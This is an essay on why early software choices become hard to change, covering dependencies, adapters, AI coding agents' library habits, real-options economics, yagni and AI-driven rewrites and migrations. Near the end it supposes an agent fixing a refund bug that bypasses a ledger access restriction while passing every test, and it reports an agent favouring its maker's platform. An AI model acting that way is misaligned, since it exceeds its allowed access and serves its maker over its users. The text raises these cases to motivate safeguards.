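Developers often don't know which indirect dependencies they have. In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu, after a dispute over a package name, withdrew more than 270 packages from npm. One was left-pad, eleven lines of code that add characters to the start of a text to bring it to a given length. Thousands of projects depended on it, mostly through other packages, and could no longer be built. Another programmer published an identical replacement within about ten minutes, but some builds kept failing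 because the replacement was numbered 1.0.0 and some popular packages depended on a package that required exactly version 0.0.3. Any of the affected developers could have written the eleven lines, but they couldn't easily change the packages that required left-pad. npm ended the disruption after about two and a half hours by restoring the old version.

More often, maintainers abandon a project. Its package stays available and causes no problems until somebody finds a security flaw or a new version of the language breaks it. Every user then has to repair or replace it at a time they did not choose.

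Agents may make dependencies harder to change by starting from old versions. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, against 1.64% for people. Of the vulnerable versions agents chose, 36.8% needed a major upgrade to reach a safe release, compared with 12.9% for people. Such a project must handle breaking changes before it can fix the vulnerability. The comparison is rough because the agents and people may have been working on different tasks. Still, a safe version already existed for about 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices, so most were avoidable. Models may be recalling version numbers from outdated training data.

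### When an adapter layer is worth writing

An *adapter layer* is a small piece of a project's own code that sits between the rest of the project and a dependency. In the dental service, it could be one file with a function that takes a patient and returns the dates of the next visits. Only that file would call the calendar library. The rest of the code would receive ordinary dates, so a later agent could replace the library by rewriting and testing that one file.

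The layer takes time to write and maintain, and anyone tracing a fault has one more file to read. It can also hide useful features. If the library can skip public holidays but the adapter doesn't expose that option, somebody will have to extend the adapter or, more likely, will call the library directly, which defeats the adapter's purpose. An agent that has seen only one calendar library may also copy its design into the adapter, including its odd numbering of days, and the adapter code for a second library then has to convert everything to match.

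Wrapping a language's standard library is usually wasted effort, because the library rarely changes in ways that break programs. The same is true of wrapping dependencies in a script that will soon be deleted. Wrapping a web framework also achieves little. The framework and the project's code call each other, and the framework determines how that code is organised, so an adapter would end up almost as large as the framework itself. For something the size of left-pad, copying the code into the project is simpler. An adapter also wouldn't have helped most of the projects that left-pad broke, because they never called it directly.

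Adapters are most useful for services that a company might really replace, such as a payment provider or a supplier of text messages, particularly if they charge for use. But an adapter only covers calls to the service. If the practice has stored the payment provider's customer numbers, or if patients' saved cards exist only on the provider's computers, the practice still has to move that data when it switches. Keeping a supplier's types out of the database and the public API takes less work than writing a full adapter, and it protects the parts that are hardest to change.

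### Which libraries and services agents choose

If agents trained on similar data install the same calendar library in thousands of projects, a flaw in it affects all of them at once. The library's popularity may also reinforce itself, much as in Arthur's model of adoption, because public code that uses the library can end up in the training data of later models. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) describes such a bias towards languages and frameworks that are already popular. But a widely used library is also more likely to have maintainers, good documentation and people who report its bugs, so each project may be right to choose it even if the projects' combined reliance on it creates a shared risk.

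*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across hundreds of varied, self-contained Python tasks. In existing projects, by contrast, *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) counted 3,988 different outside packages across 7,888 pull requests, though only 1.3% of agents' pull requests added a new dependency. Agents probably follow a project's earlier choices where there are any and otherwise fall back on habit. If so, their habits matter most when a project is new, and later agents will tend to keep whatever the first one installed.

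Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 2,430 requests such as "add user authentication" in four starter projects, without naming any product. Within the same programming ecosystem, the three Claude models tested most often chose the same product in 18 of 20 categories. GitHub Actions, which runs tests automatically, was chosen 94% of the time in its category, and the payment service Stripe 91% of the time in its own. Redux, a well-known tool for managing data in web pages, was never the first choice. The agreement is unsurprising because the three models come from one company and share much of their training data. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a product was chosen because it was better or because it appeared more often in that data. Their company, Amplifying, sells such benchmarks to the makers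 of developer tools.

The defaults can change quickly. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Fable Actually Chooses*, repeated the test with the newer Claude Fable 5 and found that the most common choice had changed in six categories. Overall, Fable most often wrote the feature from scratch, doing so in 21.4% of its choices, compared with 11% for the older Sonnet 4.5. For caches, which store recent results so that a program needn't compute them again, the figure rose from 0% to 57%. Custom code reduces dependence on outside libraries, but thousands of projects could still contain nearly the same cache with the same mistake, and no maintainer could fix them all with one release.

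An agent's choices can also depend on the language of the request and the company behind the agent. Amplifying compared Claude with the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 and found that the same questions led to different choices in English and Chinese. It also reports that OpenAI's Dots agent builds apps on OpenAI's own platform by default. Variety in agents' choices makes it less likely that one failure will affect many systems at once. But an agent that favours its maker's platform is a separate concern, because the maker gains when customers find it hard to leave.

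*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examines 61,565 Python programs submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a data-science site. Such programs often set a random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a run repeatable. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs with a seed used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. The wording of the code also grew more alike, while the overall approaches stayed as varied as before. Burtch suggests that people specify the method they want and leave the rest to the AI model's defaults. Contest programs seldom need years of maintenance, so the study does not measure how hard these choices are to change later. But a person who asks an agent for an appointments service is also likely to let it choose the calendar library, the error format and the order of a list, which become hard to change once other software depends on them.

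Newer models seem to prepare for some replacements. In 53 of its 163 custom solutions, Fable named a product that could take over later, usually behind a small interface like an adapter's. For all 16 home-made caches, it named Redis, a separate program that several copies of a service can share. In one case, Fable explained that an in-memory cache suited a service running as a single process, and that a team could switch to Redis once there were several processes. Unlike the invoicing agent, Fable recorded there the event that should prompt a review.

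Ong and Vikati recorded these notes without testing whether the replacements would work. A simple in-memory cache may return the same object the program stored, so a caller that edits the object also changes the cached version. Redis returns a separate copy each time. If part of the program has come to rely on the shared object, switching to Redis by replacing the one file behind the interface will break that part.

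## When to commit, when to wait and what flexibility is worth

An agent that writes a simple cache now and names Redis as a later replacement is judging that switching will be practical. It could instead have waited to build the cache until it knew more, or spent longer making the first version easy to replace. Economists have studied these same options since the 1970s, mostly for land and factories, and the basic calculations need little more than multiplication and some estimates.

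### Waiting in order to learn

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a planner should develop wild land that nobody can restore afterwards. Claude Henry published a similar analysis in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. The planner can develop the land in the first period, or preserve it and decide again in the second, after learning what the land is worth developed and what it is worth preserved.

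Let *B* be the benefit of leaving the land alone in the first period, and let *P* and *D* be the second-period benefits of preserved and developed land. E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Waiting is then worth

- *B* + E[max(*P*, *D*)] if the planner will learn the answer, and
- *B* + max(E[*P*], E[*D*]) if the planner will not.

A planner who learns which use is better can pick it in every case, while one who learns nothing has to pick the use that is better on average. Learning therefore never makes waiting less valuable. *Quasi-option value* is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, Fisher included, used only the averages, which leaves this value out.

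Suppose an agent has to add an export feature to an accounting program, and customers will need one of two formats, each equally likely. The right format is worth 100, and the wrong one is worth nothing until the company switches, which costs 80. Waiting a month costs 10 in delayed sales, but by then the company will know which format customers need.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
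| Commit now | 100 − ½ × 80 | 60 |
| Wait a month and learn the answer | 100 − 10 | 90 |
| Wait a month and learn nothing | 100 − ½ × 80 − 10 | 50 |

The quasi-option value is 90 − 50 = 40, the average switching cost the company avoids by learning. The delay costs 10, so the company gains 30 by waiting.

If switching costs *S* instead of 80, committing now yields 100 − *S*/2, which is less than the 90 from waiting only when *S* is more than 20. In general, waiting is better if the chance of guessing wrong, times the switching cost, exceeds the cost of the delay. The switching cost here is the cost on the day the company would discover its mistake. An agent that uses today's figure will commit too readily, because hardening raises the cost in the meantime.

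Higher switching costs reduce the value of committing now only up to a point. If switching cost more than 100, the company would drop the export rather than fix it, so committing now is worth at least 50 however expensive switching becomes. Arrow and Fisher's land is past that point, because no payment can undo the development.

The case for waiting depends on learning something. The OECD lists the opportunity to gather new information as a condition for quasi-option value, along with uncertainty and irreversibility. If the month has only a chance *s* of revealing the right format, waiting is worth 50 + 40*s*, which beats 60 only when *s* is above 25%. An agent that can't name what it expects to learn by postponing a decision is probably delaying at a loss.

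Arrow and Fisher's original model also assumes that information arrives with time, whether or not anybody develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*. This assumption often fails for software, because a company may learn which format its customers need only by shipping one and hearing their complaints. If that is the only way to find out, waiting a month is worth 50 and the company should commit now. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also found that some conclusions change when a planner can choose to develop only part of the land. An agent can often do something similar by giving the export to a few customers first.

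### The same choice over many periods

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) treats the opportunity to invest as a financial option, a right to buy something later at a known price. A firm can pay *I* for a project worth *V*, or keep the right to do so next period. If *r* is the interest rate per period and *F* is the value of holding the opportunity, then

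*F*(today) = max{*V* − *I*, E[*F*(next period)] / (1 + *r*)}.

To solve this, the firm starts at the last date on which it could invest, when it must either invest or give up, and works backwards. At each earlier date it compares the value of investing at once with the average discounted value of still having the choice.

In *Business Value of Options in SW Products, Projects & Processes*, Sullivan applies the idea to a company that is considering restructuring a program for $1.6 million. The restructuring will be worth $3 million in today's money if one of the company's customers wins a contract, because demand will then be high, and $1 million otherwise. The chances are even, so restructuring now yields $400,000 on average. But the company could wait a year and restructure only if the customer wins. At 10% interest, paying $1.6 million in a year costs about $1,454,000 in today's money,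 so waiting yields $1,546,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $773,000 on average.

Waiting becomes even more attractive when the possible outcomes are further apart. If the restructuring were worth either $4 million or nothing, doing it now would still yield $400,000, but waiting would yield $1,273,000, because the company could skip the restructuring if it turned out to be worth nothing.

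Sullivan's example assumes that waiting is free, which it rarely is. A company that waits a year to restructure a messy program works more slowly during that year. If the slower work costs more than $373,000, the difference between the two original figures, the company should restructure immediately.

Fisher treats Dixit and Pindyck's option value as equivalent to quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that they can differ. Quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to somebody who waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures what a firm gains from being allowed to wait. In the export example, quasi-option value is 40 and Dixit and Pindyck's is 30. The difference matters because a positive quasi-option value doesn't by itself justify waiting. If the month's delay cost 45, learning would still be worth 40, but waiting would yield 55 and committing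 60.

### Paying for flexibility now

Often an agent cannot wait. It has to store invoice amounts somehow on the first day, and any table it creates will include or omit a currency. It can still spend a little more to make a later change cheaper. The extra work, *k*, is worth it if

*k* < *p* × *δ* × *s*,

where *p* is the probability that the change will come, *δ* is the discount factor (what one unit of cost at that time is worth today), and *s* is the saving at the time of change.

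Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026), in *Strategic Technical Debt*, derive a fuller version for start-ups choosing between a quick build and a sturdy one. Their version adds the extra value the sturdy build would still have if the product failed, multiplied by the probability of failure. For instance, a start-up that abandons its invoicing product may be able to reuse well-built login code in its next one. So a team that expects to redirect its work after a failure has more reason to build carefully than a team that would simply stop. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test the rule on real projects.

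For the invoicing service's missing currency, the saving depends on when the first foreign customer arrives. The figures below are invented and use a discount rate of 10% a year and a 90% chance that no foreign customer ever arrives.

| First foreign customer | Chance | Work without a currency column | Work with one | Chance × discount × saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1, table nearly empty | 1% | 3 hours | 1 hour | 0.02 hours |
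| Month 6, a report and two programs read amounts | 3% | 45 hours | 5 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Month 12, customers' scripts read the export | 6% | 260 hours | 10 hours | 13.6 hours |

The expected saving is nearly 15 hours. If the column takes two hours to add and test, the agent should add it, and would still be right to if all the chances were a fifth as large. An agent that used the first day's switching cost would decide not to add the column, because a 10% chance of saving two hours is worth only 12 minutes.

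Almost all of the saving comes from the last row, so the company could also put off adding the column until shortly before the export ships. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari find that repairs are best made just before the point of commitment if leaving the problem in place costs nothing until then, because many products never get that far. Waiting is a poor choice for the currency column, since every invoice stored in the meantime may lose a fact that nobody can recover. An agent in a later session might also ship the export without knowing that the column was planned. Postponing the repair makes sense for a fault that loses no information, such as a clumsy function name inside one program.

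Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari call a shortcut "contagious" when the effort to repair it grows as other components build on it. They leave that growth out of their formal model, but they recommend reclassifying a shortcut when it gains its first outside dependent. This suits an agent well, because it can often observe a new dependent but can only guess when one will arrive.

### Modules as options

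A program with separable parts gives its owner many small options. Suppose a team rewrites both halves of a program, and each new half is equally likely to turn out 10 better or 10 worse than the old one. If the halves are so entangled that the team has to accept or reject the whole rewrite, it gains 20 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average gain of 5. If it can accept or reject each half separately, the average gain is 5 per half, or 10 in total.

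Baldwin and Clark, in *Design Rules, Volume 1* (2000), built a theory of the computer industry on this effect. They divide a design into hidden modules, which designers can change without affecting the rest, and visible design rules, which every module must obey. An adapter's internal code is a hidden module, and the function the rest of the program calls is a design rule. Carliss Baldwin gave the example of IBM's System/360 on The Innovation Show. Before it, customers had to rewrite their software for every faster machine, so they refused to upgrade. IBM's engineers then set rules that let the same software run on each successor.

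The theory puts a value on each module. In the version that Sullivan presents, a module is worth the largest value, over all numbers of attempts *k*, of

*σ* × √*n* × *Q*(*k*) − *c* × *k* − *Z*.

Here *σ* is the module's technical potential, or how widely the value of new versions varies, and *n* is its size. *Q*(*k*) is how good the best of *k* attempts is likely to be, counted as zero if all are worse than the existing module. Each attempt costs *c*, and *Z* is the cost of the changes a replacement requires elsewhere.

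If *σ* × √*n* is 100, each attempt costs 25 and *Z* is 10, one attempt is worth 5, two are worth 8 and three are worth 4. The team should try two new versions and keep the better one if it improves on the old. Once *Z* rises above about 18, no number of attempts is worthwhile, so the option has no value. The dental practice's calendar library reaches that point when dozens of files call it directly, and replacing it is then not worthwhile even if a much better library comes along.

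*The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) assesses whether to divide up a system by adding up the values of its modules and subtracting the cost of creating the modular structure. That cost can be considerable. *Valuing modularity as a real option* (Gamba and Fusari, 2009) notes that it usually rises with the number of modules, and that designers have to know how all the parts depend on each other before they can write the design rules. An agent seldom knows these dependencies on the first day of a project. If it draws the module boundaries in the wrong places, each later change will cross several modules, and the design rules will be hard to change because every module is built to them.

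Sullivan (1996), in *Software Design*, had already proposed treating software design as a series of irreversible investments in assets of uncertain value. Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001), in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, then applied Baldwin and Clark's theory to a small, well-known program that builds an alphabetical index of the words in a text. David Parnas had used the same example in 1972 to argue that each module should hide one decision that is likely to change. The options calculation supported his conclusion. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the theory, because people already knew which design was considered better.

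*A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design*, a later paper by Cai and Sullivan, describes the kind of decision such a theory would have to improve. Two engineers asked to restructure their program because they believed its design was slowing down every new feature. Their managers feared interrupting the revenue from new features and, with no clear estimate of the benefits, refused. According to Cai and Sullivan, the engineers had no way to quantify the problem. Cai and Sullivan also found a possibly serious gap in Baldwin and Clark's model, which left out the indirect ripple effects of replacing a module. Including them would raise *Z* and make some options worth much less than they seem.

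### How far to trust the numbers

Amram (2004), in *Why Real Options Is the Wrong Approach to Software Valuation*, rejects applying financial models to software at all. The objection is strongest against formulas such as Black–Scholes, which traders use to price options on shares. Traders can see how much share prices move, but there is no market for the risk that an invoicing service will need to handle euros. Cai and Sullivan doubt that Black–Scholes is appropriate without such a market. Sullivan's own list of difficulties includes this problem, the need for subjective judgments by experts, the weak validation of Baldwin and Clark's model, and mathematics that developers can't reasonably be expected to learn.

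The simpler calculations above don't need a market because they use the decision-maker's own probabilities and an ordinary discount rate, as Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari's model does. But without market prices, there is little to correct a bad guess. If an agent estimates a 10% chance of foreign customers and none arrive, it has learned almost nothing about whether 10% was right. A company whose agents make thousands of such estimates could record them and compare them with what happened, though the results would take months or years.

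An agent can make a sound decision from a poor estimate. In the export example, it only needs to know whether switching will cost more than 20. If its guesses range from 40 to 200, it should wait, whichever guess is right.

Systematic errors are more dangerous, because almost any precaution looks worthwhile if someone imagines a large enough disaster. Suppose an agent takes a hundred precautions at two hours each, and three of them eventually save 40 hours each. It has spent 200 hours to save 120, although each precaution may have looked like a small effort for the protection it offered. The other 97 also stay in the code, where every later reader has to work out what they are for.

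### The case for not building ahead

Programmers have a slogan against such precautions, "you aren't gonna need it", or *yagni*. It comes from Extreme Programming, a method of developing software in small steps. C2 wiki's *You Arent Gonna Need It* tells programmers never to implement something just because they expect to need it, even if they are totally sure. Usually they turn out not to need it, or to need something different.

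Fowler (2015), in *Yagni*, illustrates the drawbacks of building features early with a company that insures ships. It is adding storm risks to its pricing software and expects to need piracy risks in six months. If it builds both now and the navy wipes out the pirates, it has wasted two months of work. If the pirates survive, it still launches storm insurance two months late and loses the revenue from those months. In the meantime, the unused piracy code slows every other change. When the company starts selling piracy insurance, it may find that it built the feature wrongly and has to repair it.

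Fowler suggests that the chance of building something unnecessary is at least two in three. The figure comes from a Microsoft study in which only a third of carefully planned features improved the measures they were meant to improve. This is rough evidence for his estimate, since a feature can disappoint and still be necessary, but it is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts.

In Beck's *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, a passage that an AI model wrote for future models makes the stronger claim that building early is a loss even if the forecast is correct. The team spends money sooner than it must and gives up the option to build the right thing once it knows more. The objection that adding the feature later will be very expensive is also a forecast.

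Estimates of the hours involved often support Beck. Suppose the invoicing service already has a currency column, and an agent is considering adding automatic exchange rates and combined totals. Building the feature now would take 60 hours, and the extra code would slow other work by two hours a month, for a total of 84 hours over the first year. Building it a year later would take 80 hours, because more of the surrounding code would have to change.

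If there is a one-in-three chance that anyone will need it, waiting requires about 24 hours of work on average, compared with 84 for building now. Even if the need were certain, waiting would require only 73 hours in today's terms. At one-in-three odds, building early makes sense only if the later job would take more than about 277 hours. The case for waiting is stronger still because these figures leave out whatever else the agent could have built in the first 60 hours.

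If a product fails, most of the repairs postponed during its development never need to be done. In Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari's illustrative calculation, when a product has a 30% chance of succeeding, 100 hours of postponed repairs are equivalent to about 23 hours of work today. They make an exception for shortcuts that do harm whether or not the product succeeds, such as keeping no backups of irreplaceable data.

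The argument is much weaker for the currency column. If adding it now takes two hours and would save 250 hours on a change a year later, the work is worthwhile when the probability of that change is above about 0.9%. Beck is right that a long retrofit is a forecast, but so is a short one. The option argument also favors adding the column now. A team can wait to build currency conversion without losing anything, because it can look up past exchange rates later. But it can't look up a currency that the service never recorded, so leaving out the column gives up an option.

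Defenders of yagni allow for much of this. The C2 wiki doesn't forbid flexible code, and Fowler exempts anything that adds no complexity, as well as work that makes software easier to modify. Fowler also recommends imagining the later change in detail, which sometimes reveals a small precaution worth taking now, such as keeping error messages in one table to make later translation easier. Willison (2021), in *PAGNIs*, endorses Luke Page's list of exceptions, which includes API version numbers, a creation time for each database row, and support for several of something where a user has only one today. These take little work to add early but can take much more later.

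Fowler concedes that yagni sometimes leads to an expensive change, but believes that such cases are rare and that people remember them too well. Basecamp had to explain its five-hour outage to customers, but a team that sensibly decides not to build a framework has no similar reason to write about it publicly. An agent that has read thousands of accounts of such failures may overestimate how often they happen.

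### A procedure for an agent

For most small choices, an agent can pick the simplest option and move on. When a choice affects stored data, a public interface or a dependency that many files will use, the agent can go through the following steps.

1. Name the next event that would make the choice expensive to change, such as the first outside program to read the data. If no such event is in sight, take the simplest version.
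2. Search the request and the project for evidence that already answers the question. It takes a minute to find a web page announcing an office in Toronto.
3. If the answer is likely to arrive before that event, and the feature can wait, multiply the chance of guessing wrong by the switching cost on the day the mistake would come to light. Wait if the result is larger than the cost of the delay.
4. Otherwise, find the smallest change that would keep the alternatives open, and include its upkeep in the price. Pay for it if the price is less than the probability of the change, times the discount factor, times the saving at the time of change.
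5. Write the assumption and the event into the project's notes, and repeat the calculation when the event approaches.

When the estimates are poor, the agent can work out how likely the change would have to be for a precaution to be worthwhile. If a precaution takes two hours and would save between 50 and 300 hours should the change come in a year's time, the threshold is somewhere between 0.7% and 4.4%. An agent that can only put the chance at perhaps 5%, perhaps 30%, can still justify the precaution, because even 5% is above that range.

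If the ranges overlap, the agent should record any fact that nobody could recover later, as long as storing it is cheap and lawful, and should leave out extra structure that nobody has requested, such as plug-in systems and settings. It should also limit the total time it spends on precautions in one task, since a hundred small ones can take more time than fixing the problems they prevent. The agent should ask a person about the few remaining choices where both the precaution and the mistake would take a lot of time or money and the evidence doesn't favour either.

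## Whether cheap AI-written code makes early decisions matter less

All of these calculations depend on the cost of switching later, and AI agents are making much of the work of switching cheaper. If an agent can rewrite a program overnight, a company could accept whatever structure the first agent chose and replace it when a problem appears. In the post *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, Ayende asks whether maintainability still matters if a model can regenerate the whole system for each new feature. On his website, The Phoenix Architecture, the programmer Chad Fowler predicts that rewrites will become routine and that code will be an intermediate product rather than the final one.

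The argument is strongest as a comparison of prices. Careful early design takes people's time, which has not become cheaper. If three engineers spend a day debating a program's structure, the company pays for 24 hours of work to avoid a rewrite that may never be necessary and that an agent might do for a few hundred dollars. A later rewrite also benefits from what the company has learned since. Lower costs also make experiments more attractive. In the earlier example of Baldwin and Clark's theory, trying two new versions of a module was worth 8 after costs when each attempt cost 25. If each cost 2.5, they would be worth 53.

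### Rebuilding a whole program

The best evidence that AI can rewrite software cheaply comes from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with the evaluation group METR. An agent has to recreate an existing command-line program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and check its work against example tests. It succeeds only if its program's output exactly matches the original's on every test, including the roughly one-third that the agent never saw.

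One of the 25 programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, failing one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 led the benchmark in June 2026 with a solve rate of 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The benchmark's developers, quoted in Import AI (2026), estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Several stronger models have come out since June.

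Some of the programs are open-source projects that the models probably saw in training. But the models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed to rebuild some they showed signs of having memorized, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of the results.

An agent in this test can always find out exactly what the new program should do by running the old one. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a similar benchmark from Meta, in which four leading agents spent 23 to 34% of their actions running the original program to learn how it behaved.

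A company that wants its invoicing service in another programming language has the same advantage, but a company that wants to correct an early decision doesn't, because the new program has to behave differently from the old one. For example, an agent can't learn how to total dollars and euros from an invoicing service built for one currency, and any tests it derives from that service will require the wrong total.

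Agents also find it harder to copy a program exactly when they cannot see the tests. In Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), agents translate a program from its source code into another language, and hidden tests grade the result. By late October 2026 the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed about 70% of the tests, and Opus 4.7 passed 44%. Complete copies were rare. Claude Fable 5 produced 6 in 120 translations of command-line programs, and GPT-6 Astra produced none, although it passed more tests on average. A translation that passes most of the tests may be an excellent start, but by Hyrum's law some client probably depends on the behaviour it gets wrong.

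### Changing programs that are in use

Some of Google's identifiers were only 32 bits wide, the same mistake that had stopped Basecamp for five hours. An early attempt to widen one kind of identifier by hand took Google about two years. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers then used language models to widen 39 kinds in twelve months.

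Much of the difficulty is finding every line that assumes the old width. In the paper's example, a toy shop's program checks whether a toy is new by shifting an identifier 31 places to read its first bit. After the change, it has to shift by 63. The old line still compiles, and a text search for the identifier's name doesn't flag the 31.

The system followed references up to five steps from the identifier through an index of all Google's code, and a model edited the files the system found. The system discarded any edit that failed to compile or broke a test. Developers then checked the remaining edits and sent them to the teams that owned the code.

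The developers submitted 595 changes. The model did 69% of the work, measured by characters edited. It wrote 36% of the changes alone, people revised its work in another 38%, and people wrote the remaining 26% themselves. The developers estimated that the system halved the total time, though nobody had timed the work. The model was much weaker than current ones, so an agent could probably do a larger share today.

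A better model would help less with the final stage. The two most widely used identifiers, which account for about half of all the edits, needed a slow release while their owners watched for faults, and the system did not help with that.

*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa et al., 2025) reports similar limits in other projects. One project converted 5,359 test files to a newer testing library in three months, and about 87% of the AI-written code was committed unchanged. The engineers limited the number of changes each week because reviewers could not keep up. Another project replaced an old date library whose types appeared in the interfaces between components. The engineers could not change thousands of uses at once, so they had to add functions that converted between old and new dates wherever migrated components connected to unmigrated ones.

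Google had every affected caller in one repository, an index of how they were connected, tests that ran automatically and 306 reviewers across 149 teams. A small company can search its own code just as thoroughly, because there is less of it, but it may have few useful tests. If the agent that assumed dollars also wrote the tests, those tests will contain the same assumption.

Larger projects have followed. Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, analyze almost 40,000 code changes that Google made so that its software could run on Arm processors as well as x86. AI did some of the steps. Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration*, used agents to move YouTube's machine-learning models from one software framework to another. For two of these models, engineers needed about two and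 five hours to review and fix the agents' work, compared with 16 and 32 hours to do the whole job by hand. The existing code often had no tests, and setting up a test to check that the old and new versions produced the same numbers could be as hard as the migration itself.

The clearest evidence that getting decisions on proposed code changes remains difficult comes from Bloomberg. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,333 generated changes. After at least two months, the teams that owned the code had accepted 729 of them and had made no decision on most of the others.

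In one campaign, which moved C++ projects to a new build system, the pipeline could compile each project and run its tests before asking anyone to review the change. Teams accepted 34.2% of those changes. In the other, which changed how Python programs were packaged, a wrong dependency might not show up until the team deployed the program, and teams accepted only 10.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the Python programs were also more varied. Neither migration was urgent, so some teams may have had more important work. But a faster model would not have given them more time to review and deploy the changes.

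### What a rewrite leaves in place

Even a perfect rewrite changes only what the owner controls. If the company rebuilds its invoicing service overnight, the new program still opens the same 300,000 rows without currencies, and the customers' scripts still read the amount from the third column. The staff who send the invoices still reach for buttons where they used to be. *Software Architecture After AI* estimates that the cost of reversing most code-level decisions has fallen roughly tenfold. It lists data, users' trust and boundaries between services as exceptions, because the code was never the main difficulty in changing them.

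Programmers often define a system's architecture as the decisions that are hard to change. In *Most of Your Architecture Was Just Expensive Code* (The Phoenix Architecture, 2026), Chad Fowler argues that this definition mixes decisions on which the system's meaning depends with decisions that lasted only because rewriting the code took a lot of work. He proposes a test to separate them: "If I regenerated the system tomorrow and this changed, would I care?" A different web framework probably wouldn't matter, but it would matter if the payments code could suddenly edit the accounting ledger, or if a repeated request charged a customer twice.

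The test helps a team find rules worth writing down before an agent replaces the code that contains them. It is less useful for predicting how hard a change will be, because some of the hardest things to change are things nobody wants to keep. No one at the dental practice chose the order of its appointments list, and the invoicing company would like to get rid of its bare amounts. The Phoenix Architecture partly allows for this by noting that a failure after a rewrite can reveal a requirement nobody knew about, but by then the waiting-room display has already shown the wrong names.

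The table applies the distinction to choices from the earlier examples.

| Early choice | What an agent can redo cheaply | What stays expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Web framework or programming language | Almost all of the code | Checking that the new version behaves like the old one |
| Calendar library | The 140 calls in 60 files | Stored visits in the library's format, and the reminder app that reads them |
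| Width of an identifier | The types throughout the company's code | Partners' programs that still read 32 bits |
| Order of a list in an API | The line that sorts it | Outside programs that rely on the old order |
| Currency of an amount | The column, the reports and the export code | Old invoices in an unknown currency, and customers' scripts |

For a decision in the first row, the argument that easy rewriting makes early choices matter less is largely right. An agent should pick a sensible framework and start work. An adapter that only makes 140 calls easier to replace is also much less valuable now, but it is still worth keeping the library's format out of the database.

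In the currency example, faster coding strengthens the case for acting early. The earlier estimate was that adding currencies after a year would take 260 hours. Suppose that 100 of those hours are spent on the company's own code, 40 on sorting out old invoices and 120 on helping customers with their scripts. If agents cut the coding to 10 hours, the total falls only to 170. But agents also make it quicker to add the currency column at the start. Suppose that this takes 12 minutes instead of two hours, and that adding currencies a year later would still take 10 hours with the column in place. The column would then save 160 hours, or about 145 in today's terms at the earlier discount rate of 10% a year. It is worth adding if the chance of needing it is above about 0.14%, down from 0.9%.

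### Building faster on an early choice

Agents can also make a decision hard to reverse sooner. An O'Reilly article argues that slow construction used to help catch bad designs, since a questionable one took months to build and somebody usually noticed the problem in the second month. Now a team can build a set of services in a week and live with the design for years. Intelligence Snacks, summarizing a conversation between programmers, similarly warns that an early choice about data or background tasks can spread through a codebase within weeks.

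If the choice spreads only through the company's own code, an agent may be able to undo it almost as quickly as it spread. The risk is greater when the agent also finishes the parts that outsiders use. In the original invoicing example, the salesperson billed a client in Toronto before the export button existed, so the company could notice the problem while it still controlled every program involved. An agent could have built the service, the API and the export in one afternoon. The first Canadian invoice would have come no sooner, so customers would have had months to write scripts that relied on the bare amount.

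If only customers' complaints can reveal a mistake, releasing early means those complaints come sooner, perhaps when just three customers use the export. Whether speed helps or hurts therefore depends on whether the mistake comes to light before many outsiders rely on the choice.

The evidence for this opposite effect still comes mostly from practitioners' experience. The Phoenix Architecture relays an account by Dex Horthy of the company HumanLayer, whose team tried to develop software with almost no human involvement. After several serious failures, the team reportedly found it easier to rebuild parts of the system by hand than to recover from what the agents had produced. In SlopCodeBench, which makes agents extend their own earlier code, the cost per checkpoint also rises as the work continues.

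The effort of changing code also protected some decisions that a company wanted to keep. If changing who may edit the ledger took six months, nobody did it casually. Now an agent fixing a refund bug can bypass the restriction in seconds and still pass every test. Chad Fowler recommends an automatic check that rejects any payments code that directly accesses the ledger's storage. The team should record the reason for the check beside it, because otherwise an agent that encounters it five years later cannot tell whether it is still needed.

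## Whether AI agents notice that a choice will bind them later

An agent will record the reason for a decision only if it realises that the reason will matter later. An agent that notices a choice will be hard to reverse may say so when asked, raise the problem unprompted, or act on it by choosing differently, leaving a note or waiting.

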